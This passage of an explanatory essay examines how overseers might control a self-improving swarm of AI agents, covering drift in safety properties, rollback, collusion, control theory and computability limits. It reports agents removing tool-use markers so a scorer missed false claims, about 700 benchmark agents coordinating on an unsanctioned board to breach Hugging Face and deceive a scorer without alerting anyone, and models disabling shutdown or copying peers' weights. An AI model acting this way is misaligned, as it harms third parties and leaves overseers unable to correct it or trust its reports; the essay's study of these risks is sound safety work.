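The first line follows from the successor's design. The second looks harmless, but the hub cannot prove it in general. The obstacle is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □*S* for "*T* proves *S*". Then, for any statement *S*:

if *T* proves (□*S* → *S*), then *T* proves *S*

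In other words, *T* can prove "if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true" only when it can already prove *S*. So the hub can take the second step only for actions whose safety it can already prove directly. It cannot prove the general claim that would let it trust the successor's unfamiliar actions. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where *S* is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. If *T* could prove that it never proves *S*, then by Löb's theorem *T* would also prove *S*.

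The hub can prove a *weaker* system sound. If its own system is *T* plus the assumption that whatever *T* proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses *T* alone. But that successor can only approve one that uses a still weaker system. A hub that starts with a hundred such assumptions stacked on each other can approve a hundred generations, each using a weaker system than the one before, but the last generation can't approve a successor this way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff examined several ways around this obstacle, all of which have drawbacks.

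In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares explain why the hub must rely on the general argument instead of predicting what its successor will do. If it could predict every action of a more intelligent system, it would already be as intelligent. The title refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of portraying characters cleverer than their author. Later work on *logical induction*, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, offered a partial solution. A system that reasons this way can come to trust its own future beliefs without proving them sound, though the known method needs far more computation than any real machine could perform.

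The obstacle rules out one kind of guarantee, in which each version certifies the next with complete certainty and loses nothing on the way. The laboratory therefore has to rely on evidence, which leaves some chance of error at every revision. The obstacle does not show that the successor would be unsafe, or that self-improvement has to end badly. People also train successors without being able to prove their own reasoning sound.

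### How small failures add up

Suppose each revision of the hub has a 99% chance of preserving a property the overseers care about, such as reporting every deleted safety test, and that the property never returns once lost. If the revisions are independent, the chance that the property survives 100 of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At one revision a day, 100 revisions take a little over three months.

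If the overseers add a check that catches nine in ten of the failures before the hub installs the revisions, the chance of losing the property falls to 0.001 per revision. The property then survives 100 revisions with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90. To have the same chance of surviving 1,000 revisions, the chance of loss per revision would have to be about 1 in 9,500. The overseers could hardly confirm a rate that low by observation, since they would need about 28,500 revisions in a row without a failure to be 95% confident of it.

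The risks from successive revisions may not be independent, and this can help the overseers. If a single feature of the hub's design decides whether the property survives, and 99% of designs have that feature, then the property has a 0.99 probability of lasting through all 100 revisions and otherwise fails immediately. But the check's failures can also be correlated. If all the dangerous changes are of a kind it cannot recognise, it catches none of them, and the probability that the property survives returns to 0.37.

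A check that can itself be revised does worse than a fixed one. If it starts by catching 90% of failures and loses 1% of its remaining power at each revision, as the hub's approval rule might, it catches only about a third of failures after 100 revisions. The chance that the property has survived is then 0.65, compared with 0.90 under a fixed check.

Choosing the best of many changes can be riskier still. The 1% figure assumes that the hub receives one change at a time and accepts it if it passes. Suppose instead that workers submit 50 variants in each round and the hub installs the one with the highest score. Suppose also that one variant in a hundred breaks the safety property, and that breaking it always brings the highest score because honest reporting takes time. The chance that a round includes at least one such variant is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. With the check in place, the chance that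 one gets through is still about 5% per round, and the property survives 100 rounds less than 1% of the time. This can happen without any bad intentions from the workers, because the hub selects for high scores even when they conflict with the property.

### Safety lost along the way

Zhang and colleagues saw such a conflict in a separate experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. With very long inputs, the language model sometimes claimed that it had run a program's tests and that all had passed, when it had run nothing. The researchers set the system to fix this fault. The agent's code inserted markers whenever it used a tool, and the researchers told the agents not to change them. A separate scoring program looked for places where the model had imitated the markers in plain text.

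Over 150 rounds, one version reached 1.67 out of a possible 2 honestly, for example by deleting claims about tools it had not used. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes in its line of descent. It had removed the code that inserted the markers, against instructions, so the scoring program could not detect the false claims, which continued. This happened even though the scoring program was hidden from the agents, and the researchers report that this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see it. The cheating version would have ranked best by score alone, but the researchers could find the cause of its score because they had kept a record of every change.

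Hyperagents also had a failure that the score did reveal. In a task to predict which papers a conference would accept, one generation made the reviewer so lenient that it accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%. The system recorded the over-correction in its memory and changed its criteria. This recovery is encouraging, but it depended on a test that measured the fault. If the laboratory doesn't test whether deleted tests are reported, nothing will prompt a correction.

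*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) looked for safety losses more broadly and coined the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. The paper found it in agents built on some of the best models of the time, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some agents became less safe as they accumulated memories of earlier work. Others created or reused tools with security weaknesses. Both can happen while the model's weights stay the same, so a laboratory that tests only the model before release would miss them. In a swarm with shared notes, a worker might record that skipping a review saved an hour, and thousands of others could read the note the next morning.

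These studies show that the problem occurs, but they can't establish the 1% figure in the drift example. Nobody knows how quickly a large swarm would lose a given safety property, and the rate probably varies a great deal with the property and how the swarm selects changes. Zhang and colleagues also report that they saw no harmful behaviour in the Darwin Gödel Machine's main experiments, where the agents ran in isolated environments with time limits.

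### Going back to an earlier version

The drift calculation treats every loss as permanent, but rollback, which means restoring an earlier version, can reverse a loss. Suppose each revision again has a 1% chance of losing the property, with no check beforehand. After every tenth revision, the overseers test thoroughly and restore the last good version if the property is gone. The hub then has the property about 95% of the time, however many revisions the workers make.

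For this to work, the thorough test must detect the loss, so it can't share the blind spot that let the bad change through. The workers must also have no access to the stored versions. These versions need to include the agents' notes and tools as well as the code, because a restored hub that reads the old notes may return to the same bad behavior.

If the altered hub has already released an unsafe model or copied itself elsewhere, restoring the old version does not undo that. The overseers need to test often enough to find a bad change before the hub can do something irreversible, and to hold back irreversible actions until the next test. They must also be willing to give up as many as ten revisions' worth of improvement, which is harder when the good changes are mixed with the bad one and other work already depends on them.

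### How much of AI research is automated

AI companies have already automated parts of this loop, with people still in it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development its Claude models carry out. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). At AL3, an AI system does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

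Anthropic rated 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above. None of the work it measured had reached AL5, where a system would find a problem, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without people. The laboratory imagined here would do much of its work at AL5.

The figures are Anthropic's assessment of itself, based on internal records such as Slack messages. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company also plans to let outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to its staff's, which could eventually provide a check. The share of tasks that AI leads also doesn't measure the speed of progress, because a laboratory could hand a quarter of its tasks to AI and gain little if the remaining tasks still delayed the work.

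About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. According to Mint, an automated monitor examined every action before it took effect. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions the agents made that month, or over 21,000. A second system reviewed records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week for further automated review. AI systems or other software then selected about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, for a person to see. Staff also supervise their own agents' work outside this stage of monitoring.

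Human review also slows self-improvement. The Decoder reports that human review of code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Suppose review takes a fifth of the time needed for each improvement, and AI makes everything else ten times faster. The whole process is then only about 3.6 times faster, and review takes up 71% of the remaining time. Dropping review would save the most time, so competition would put the most pressure on the step that lets people refuse a change.

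### Will improvement feed itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why Good's intelligence explosion need not follow even when machines can design better machines. If each new idea is harder to find than the last, more capable researchers may only maintain the old rate of progress.

Their model follows *algorithmic efficiency*, which rises when developers need less computation to train a model of given ability. A gain in efficiency affects the pace of further gains in two ways. It makes the next discovery easier or harder to find, and it makes AI systems more capable, so they can do more of the research. Progress accelerates without any growth in human labour or computing power if

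*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

Here *a* is the percentage by which a 1% gain in efficiency directly changes the pace of further gains, *b* is the percentage it adds to capability, and *c* is the percentage by which research speeds up for each 1% of added capability. With the invented values *a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.8, the sum *a* + *bc* is 0.8, and growth gradually slows unless people add researchers or computers. If AI systems become more useful in research and *c* rises to 1.4, the sum is 1.1, and each gain speeds up the next.

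Using Epoch AI's general index of model ability, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that self-improvement sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the gain per point at 9% since coding agents appeared, which suggests that the process was not yet sustaining itself, but they also find evidence that the gain has been rising. Even if the process became self-sustaining, it could stall if people, data or computing power became the bottleneck, or if AI systems improved at narrow research tasks without becoming better at much else.

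Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, assume more automation and get faster growth. When their simulation fully automates software research and automates 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. No real economy can grow infinitely fast, so the result is best read as a sign that the feedback has become stronger than the diminishing returns.

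Visible acceleration in AI progress would be a poor warning sign. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a number similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. Above 1, the effects of each improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. In this model, a laboratory's number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can be fast even when the number is below 1. Overseers would do better to measure the strength of the feedback directly, for example by testing how much each new version of the workers speeds up work on the next.

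Control can also weaken without acceleration. The hub in the drift example loses its safety property after a certain number of revisions, however quickly they happen. Acceleration gives the overseers less time to notice. A hundred revisions take almost two years at one a week, but about four days at one an hour.

### Improving the people as well

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control, and concludes that securing and monitoring the systems will matter much more. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster argue that developers should instead build AI that is good at doing research *with* people, from finding ideas to running experiments, so that both become more capable. They consider this safer than removing people from the research, and easier to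 achieve, since today's systems still lack some of the abilities that human researchers have. Foerster has also worked on self-improving systems himself, in *Hyperagents*.

Under co-improvement, the laboratory's overseers would require the hub to explain the scheduling patch well enough for one of them to predict its effects, and they would test that prediction as part of the approval. Workers would spend some of their time building tools that help people find faults. The capability gap might still grow, but more slowly than if only the workers improved, and the overseers would understand more of the system they were approving.

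The proposal has been argued for but not tested, and its weakness is speed. Developers can copy an improved worker thousands of times in an afternoon, while each overseer has to learn separately. Co-improvement can keep people involved only if their contribution is worth the delay, or if something other than competition determines the pace of development. Their contribution is more likely to be worth the delay now than if workers come to do every part of the research better than people can. Even then, people would have a reason to stay involved in deciding what the system should be for and which risks are acceptable.

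## When workers coordinate without the hub

Even if overseers understood the hub perfectly, they would control the swarm only to the extent that the workers act through the hub. The laboratory's three thousand workers share servers, notes and code, and any two of them can pass messages through any place where both can write. The hub never sees these messages unless someone has thought to look there.

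### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which groups of AI agents fail, including miscoordination and conflict. In *miscoordination*, agents fail to cooperate even though they have the same goal. In the laboratory, one worker might delete old training records to save storage while another is using them to compare costs. In *conflict*, agents fail to cooperate because their goals differ. Two groups of workers might each hold on to computers that the other needs, because each is rewarded only for its own experiments.

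*Collusion* is cooperation that people don't want, such as between competing sellers. The laboratory's overseers want reviewing agents to judge patches independently. If the reviewers learn to approve one another's patches because it gets all their work finished sooner, they are colluding.

A hub should help most with miscoordination, because it can compare the two workers' tasks. Collusion is harder for it to notice, since the patches arrive with the right approvals. Testing each worker separately would not reveal collusion either. Hammond and colleagues warn that developers mostly test AI systems in isolation, although errors that are acceptable in one agent can compound in a network.

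### How an error travels

A language model receives its instructions, its notes and other agents' messages as text. A worker may therefore treat a sentence in a shared file as an order or an established fact unless the surrounding software reliably marks who wrote it.

How far a mistake spreads depends on the route. Suppose one worker wrongly concludes that a safety test is obsolete and tells *m* others. Each of them spots the mistake with probability *q*, and otherwise believes it and tells *m* more. On average, each misled worker then misleads this many others:

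*m*(1 − *q*)

Suppose one of three thousand workers accepts a mistake and passes it to two others, and every worker who accepts it does the same. If no worker checks what it receives, the mistake can reach all three thousand in eleven rounds of messages. If workers catch the mistake three times out of four, each misled worker misleads only half a worker on average, and the mistake dies out after misleading about two workers, including the first.

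A mistake in a shared file can mislead many workers at once. If all three thousand read it and three-quarters spot it, 750 are still misled. But the overseers can delete the file, whereas they would have to track down every copy of a message. Both calculations assume that workers judge independently, which workers running on the same model probably don't.

Saved notes also carry the mistake forward, into the worker's later tasks and to any new worker that inherits them.

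### A message board nobody planned

The best-documented case of workers coordinating by themselves is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Two detailed accounts appeared in August, OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent six days at OpenAI. Two of the three are members of METR, and the other is a member of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

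OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the benchmark it used, ExploitGym, each agent has to exploit one specified weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

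On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help on a server that many agents used to install software. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

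The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and submitting it would have been enough to pass. But they had read the benchmark's research paper, and their written reasoning treated it as fact that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, but the mistake spread through the board, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive the scorer. Smaller mistakes spread too. One agent saw a pattern in the times at which the agents' computing environments restarted and persuaded others to hurry their plans before the next wave of restarts, which did not come when it predicted.

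On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them. The next day, about 700 agents took part in an attack that broke into the company's systems. They ran code on 41 production server instances and downloaded four private code repositories. Some press accounts wrongly report that all 1,200 agents attacked. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* makes this error at the start but later gives the figure of 700.

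### Coordinators that nobody appointed

No hub directed the agents, but some of them took on much of a hub's work. On 9 July, a new agent found the board. It had the same task as the board's creator but a much larger computing budget, so the creator sent it a file of notes and handed over the research. The new agent divided the work into several approaches and sent out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with the new agent.

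Other agents became the coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face, including the first agent to run commands on the company's servers. Most agents joined without being told to. Of 100 that joined during the busiest hour, only 25 gave an assignment from another agent as one of their reasons.

The agents also developed rules that let them claim a task, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. The rules worked unevenly. One agent announced a risky action, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, and went ahead when none arrived. After another agent accidentally posted under the wrong name and set off an unwanted action, at least 19 agents began using digital signatures to prove who had written a message. The signatures made the agents' orders to one another more trustworthy, but no person had given the agents authority to issue those orders.

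Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Many of these agents had already seen their flag and thought the scorer would disqualify them, so they had little to lose. In their reasoning, though, they often described the experiments as self-sacrifice.

### What the agents were after

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers to the benchmark in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's report gives much the same motive. Wijk and colleagues, however, conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. In their sample of 100 agents, about 60% mainly sought information about the scorer, and about 30% mainly sought solutions or other agents' records. These motives often overlapped. An AI system classified the agents, and the investigators had no time to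 check its work carefully.

The difference affects what overseers should look for, because an agent that steals answers is cheating on one task, while an agent that learns to deceive the scorer can cheat on all of them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts also contained false records of the agents' own actions. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, and the reasoning behind them concerned the automated scorer. The investigators found very little reasoning about hiding from people, though they could have missed it.

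The investigators had to rely on AI for most of the reading because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the pieces of text that models process). They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. When they asked about an agent that had submitted a malicious code change under an innocent description, one of their AI analysts suggested that this was less worrying because other agents on the board had approved it. Overseers who use a model to investigate AI agents should expect lenient judgments like this one, particularly when the agents run on the same model.

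### Seven hundred agents and no report

The agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but they rarely held back. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as manipulation.

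No agent alerted a person. A search of all the transcripts found at most six that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. Some took their concerns to the message board instead.

The 700 attackers kept their secret because they did not act independently. If each had independently had even a 1% chance of telling someone, the chance that none would tell would have been 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or less than one in a thousand. But nearly all of them ran on one model, and they could see one another continuing. One agent's only reasons for continuing were that the task was impossible and that it saw "peers doing it".

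A direct channel to the overseers would therefore be of little use unless the laboratory also told workers that reporting is part of their job. The laboratory could test whether workers report by leaving harmless but clearly forbidden proposals where they will find them.

### How people found out

OpenAI staff had seen earlier signs. Agents in training had been leaving one another notes on the same kind of server since May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents using an improvised message board during a test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents overloaded the server. OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The new board appeared the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these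 as warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's systems prompted another investigation, and on 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. OpenAI then stopped the tests, closed the places where the agents had exchanged messages and removed the accounts they had created. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

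The victim ended the attack a week before the developer knew its agents were involved. The messages also outlasted the agents that wrote them. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found access keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain control of the server.

### How far the incident generalises

The incident shows that agents can organise themselves on a large scale without being asked, even when their developer has tried to keep them apart. There was no hub, so it doesn't show a hub turning against its overseers. The agents were also being tested on how well they could attack software, with the usual safeguards reduced. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, agents compromised infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers use.

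That figure is less reassuring for a laboratory like the imagined one, because its workers do internal research, where the safeguards used for customers are often missing. The behaviour also appeared outside hacking tests. The first notes in May came from agents doing ordinary training tasks, and one agent needed a file it could not reach. Wijk and colleagues add that improvised message boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents.

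OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks they extended the habit to channels that nobody had approved. During one training run for the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as passing on data that the agents were not supposed to share, became much more common. Workers trained to cooperate through a hub might likewise learn to cooperate outside it. Because training sometimes rewarded the results of unauthorised communication, each new generation could become better at it.

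One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident "a major warning shot". A reader's comment on the post suggests that the agents may just have been trying very hard to finish their tasks, and that communication and concealment helped them do so. The evidence about impossible tasks fits this explanation well. If it is correct, the incident would be easier to prevent, since developers could remove broken tasks and reward agents for saying that they are stuck. But it should not reassure overseers much, because a self-improving swarm would also have difficult goals and would keep the versions that persist at them.

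### Models that protect other models

Agents can also collude when a difficult task doesn't explain it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study led by the computer scientist Dawn Song at Berkeley, tested models as agents at a fictional company. According to DIGIT, an agent either evaluated another agent's performance or managed the server that stored the other agent's weights. The agent got the relevant background from company documents, and Song told Fortune (2026) that the prompt did not mention protecting the other agent.

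All the models tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes protected the other agent against their instructions. They introduced errors into their answers, disabled shutdown processes or copied the other agent's weights elsewhere. Some graded accurately only when they appeared to think people were watching, and otherwise altered the scores. DIGIT gives a rate of 99% for this behaviour, but that seems to be the highest rate observed rather than an average.

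An account from Duke University (2026) cautions that the results don't imply friendship or sentience. The models may be imitating human loyalty found in their training data, or applying too broadly a rule against causing harm. The setting was also artificial, and a model that recognises a company as fictional may act as the story seems to require. These caveats would matter little to overseers who had ordered a faulty worker removed and later found a surviving copy. They would do better to have an ordinary program delete the weights, and to check the storage themselves.

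Researchers also need to separate what agents write from what they do, because agents could discuss a plot without carrying it out, or carry one out while their messages look innocent. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a shared task and a secret channel, then compares a judge's reading of their messages with measures based on their actions. Hammond and colleagues list *steganography*, hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking one, among the forms collusion can take. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote in abbreviated English, so people who knew where to look could read it.

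### Would a hub have stopped them?

A hub might have prevented the attack. The board began when a stuck agent asked for help. A hub could have accepted "this task is impossible" as an answer, checked it and assigned the agent other work. It could also have noticed that hundreds of agents were failing on the same tasks. This would work only if the hub's designers rewarded it for finding broken tasks as well as for getting tasks finished.

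Once the board existed, a hub could easily have hidden it by accident. If the hub received only the submitted flags, it would have reported that the agents had suddenly become more capable. Comparing the agents' accounts wouldn't have helped, because the agents were sharing ways to make those accounts look right. The overseers would have needed records from the shared server and a person who understood the messages. OpenAI had some of this evidence in June, but according to its report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not see how significant the evidence was.

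A hub could also have directed the attack. The agent that handed out hundreds of assignments was doing an orchestrator's job, and nothing suggests that it was built differently from the agents it directed. A hub running on the same model and rewarded for the same scores might have reached the same plan. Unlike the self-appointed coordinators, it would have had advantages including a complete list of the agents and authority the agents had learned to accept. In July, the agents duplicated work and overwrote one another's files, and a capable hub would have prevented much of this.

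Nobody has run the test with a hub, so this comparison is still conjecture. A laboratory could do so safely by giving swarms with and without a hub some impossible tasks in a sealed environment, along with a harmless shared folder that nobody mentions to them. It could then count how many workers in each swarm use the folder and how many report it, and check whether the hub mentions it in its summary.

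## What mathematical results say about control

Experiments with swarms can only show how existing systems behave, so some researchers have looked to mathematics for limits that would apply to any system, including those nobody has built yet. Some use control theory, which studies how inputs steer a system, or computability theory, which studies what questions a program can answer. Others argue from general principles about intelligence and control. All of these results depend on assumptions, and much of the disagreement is about whether a central AI and the systems it coordinates would satisfy them.

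### Steering two workers through one hub

In control theory, a system is controllable if inputs can take it from any state to any other in finite time. This definition covers only the overseers' ability to direct the system. It also demands more than they need, because they would never want to reach many of those states.

The usual starting point is a linear model, in which doubling an input doubles its effect. A list of *N* numbers, *x*, describes the system's state, and another list, *u*, describes the inputs. The state changes over time according to

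d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *Bu*

The matrix *A* records how the parts of the system affect one another, and *B* records which parts the inputs reach directly. Liu and Barabási (2015), in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, explain a test that Rudolf Kalman published in 1963. The system is controllable exactly when the matrix

[*B*, *AB*, *A*²*B*, …, *A*ᴺ⁻¹*B*]

has rank *N*, which means that its columns point in *N* independent directions. *B* contains the directions in which the inputs push the system at once. *AB* contains the directions in which those first changes push it in turn, and so on.

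Suppose the laboratory's hub has only two workers. One shortens the training code, the other shortens the test suite, and both respond only to the hub's pressure for speed, *x*₁, which the overseers can raise or lower. Let *x*₂ and *x*₃ be the amounts the two workers have cut, which change at rates *ax*₁ and *bx*₁. Kalman's matrix then has the columns (1, 0, 0), (0, *a*, *b*) and (0, 0, 0). Its rank is 2, but full control requires rank 3. If neither worker has cut anything at the start, their cuts always stay in the ratio *a* to *b*. The overseers can speed both workers up or make both undo their cuts, but they cannot shorten the training code without also shortening the test suite.

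The result changes if the workers' cuts also grow or fade by themselves at different rates. If these rates are *p* and *q*, the columns become (1, 0, 0), (0, *a*, *b*) and (0, *pa*, *qb*), and the determinant is *ab*(*q* − *p*). As long as both workers respond to the hub, the rank is 3 when *p* and *q* differ and falls back to 2 when they are equal.

A version with daily steps shows how one signal can steer two workers separately. Suppose one worker edits the training code and the other edits the test suite. Both cut one unit of code for each unit of signal, and restore code when the signal is negative. Half of the first worker's change disappears overnight, while the second worker's change lasts. The overseers send −2 on the first day, and both workers restore two units of code. Overnight, the training code loses one of those units. The overseers send +2 on the second day, and both workers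 cut two units. The training code is now one unit shorter than at the start, and the test suite is the same length.

This trick is fragile. If only 1% of the first worker's change disappeared overnight, the overseers would have to send −100 and then +100 to get the same result. The workers also don't stay where the overseers put them. By the next morning the first worker's cut has shrunk to 0.5, and any signal that restores it also shortens the test suite. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) raise both problems in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*. They argue that whether a system is *almost* uncontrollable, so that steering it takes enormous inputs, matters more in practice than whether it can be controlled in principle. They also point out that holding several quantities at chosen levels takes at least as many independent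 inputs as there are quantities. This second requirement would matter to overseers because they want the safety tests to stay intact every day.

### One input or three thousand

In a 2011 paper in *Nature*, Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási asked how many inputs it takes to control large real networks, such as food webs and power grids. Researchers rarely know the exact strength of every link in these networks, so the three used a method that needs only a map of which links exist. According to *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017), they found that the number of inputs depends mainly on how many links each node has, and that sparse networks with very uneven connections need the most. Inputs tend to reach the best-connected nodes only indirectly, which *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) describes as perhaps the method's most striking feature.

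For one hub with three thousand workers, the method gives three thousand independent inputs. The overseers would need one input to the hub and one directly to each of 2,999 workers. This looks like strong evidence against steering a swarm through a hub.

Cowan and colleagues show that the number of inputs needed to control a network depends heavily on the 2011 model's assumption that each node keeps its state forever unless something else acts on it. In most real systems, nodes also change on their own, as when molecules break down or nerve cells return to a resting level. If every node has its own rate of change, a single input at the hub is enough for almost any choice of parameter values. The same star network therefore needs either three thousand inputs or one, depending on whether the model assumes that a worker left alone keeps its state. Cowan and colleagues call the single-input result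 mathematically true but "neither reasonable nor practical" for real networks, and they take it as a reason to doubt the whole method.

Liu and Barabási respond that the nodes' rates are often related. If every node has the same rate, the network needs as many inputs as it would if no node had one. Workers that are copies of one model might come close to this case, and overseers would then find it hard to steer them to different states with a shared signal. The number of inputs also affects the energy needed for control. In one class of linear models, the energy needed to steer *N* nodes in the hardest direction through a single input grows roughly as *e*ᴺ. With several inputs, the exponent is *N* divided by the number of inputs. For 100 nodes, using ten inputs instead of one would reduce this factor from about 10⁴³ to about 22,000.

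### Why this is only an analogy

In the star model, the hub affects every worker through the same number. A real hub can write a different message to each worker, which is mathematically like having many separate outputs. The result therefore applies most directly to things that all workers share, such as a common reward for speed. If that reward makes one worker cut costs and another cut safety tests, the overseers can't adjust it to restore the safety tests without also affecting the cost cutting.

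AI agents are also far from linear. A worker told twice to save money doesn't save twice as much, and a small change in wording can produce a completely different plan. Liu and Barabási report that researchers hoped for equally general results about nonlinear systems, but a general theory may not be feasible. The available tests mostly establish weaker properties, such as which nearby states a system can reach. In a self-improving swarm, *A* also keeps changing. Nobody knows how to write down *A* for a language model agent, or which numbers would describe the agent's state.

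The model is still useful for thinking about reports. Control theorists call a system *observable* if its outputs over time reveal its internal state. Suppose the hub reports only the total that the two workers have cut, and half of the first worker's cut disappears overnight while the second's remains. If the total falls from 10 units today to 8 tomorrow with no new signal, the first worker must have cut 4 units and the second 6. If neither worker's cuts fade, the total stays at 10, and further reports will never reveal who cut what. The overseers would then need a separate figure for the test suite.

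### From the halting problem to harm

Results from computability theory don't depend on a linear model. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would run forever if the checker predicted that it would stop, and would stop otherwise. The checker would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

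Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021, apply this to harmful AI. They call a superintelligence containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm to people, and allows it to act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a function that takes any program and any input and correctly reports whether running them would harm people. To show that no such function exists, the paper constructs a program called HaltHarm, which works in two steps:

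1. Run a given program *T* on a given input *I*, in isolation, where it cannot hurt anyone.
2. If *T* stops, do something that harms people.

HaltHarm harms people if and only if the program *T* stops on input *I*. A function that always recognised harm could also be used to determine whether *T* stops, for every *T* and *I*, which Turing proved impossible. Extending this result to a superintelligence requires assuming that the machine can run any program on any input and has at least one harmful action available. Deciding whether it will do harm then includes deciding all the cases that no checker can settle.

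Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people may not even be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived.

The proof is correct, but it depends on a definition of containment that requires the strategy to allow *everything* that is harmless. A laboratory could instead block whatever it cannot prove safe. It would then always reject HaltHarm, even when *T* never stops and nobody would be hurt. It would also reject some useful patches, and the theorem doesn't determine how many. If it rejected nearly all of them, the laboratory would be safe from its hub but would get little work out of it.

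The assumption that a superintelligence can run any program is also weaker evidence of danger than it looks. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, and so can a patient person with pencil and paper, as Turing remarked in a passage that Alfonseca and colleagues quote. Employers can still control their staff, so this ability alone does not rule out control. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, raises a similar worry that this style of argument would apply to all programs. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people use smartphones safely without a mathematical guarantee of safety. They doubt that similar confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, because learning systems are hard to predict. That doubt is reasonable, but they acknowledge that computability theory cannot settle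 it.

People can still settle some particular cases without a general method. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with *busy beavers*, the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. When they wrote, about 40 candidates with five states were still unresolved. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, resolved the five-state problem with a computer-checked proof. The general problem remains unsolvable, and larger cases will probably stay unresolved for much longer.

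### Programs built to be checked

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proves again that no program can test every AI system for alignment. It then proposes that developers, instead of testing arbitrary programs, build systems from parts that have a proven property and combine those parts only in ways that preserve it. Every system built this way also has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.

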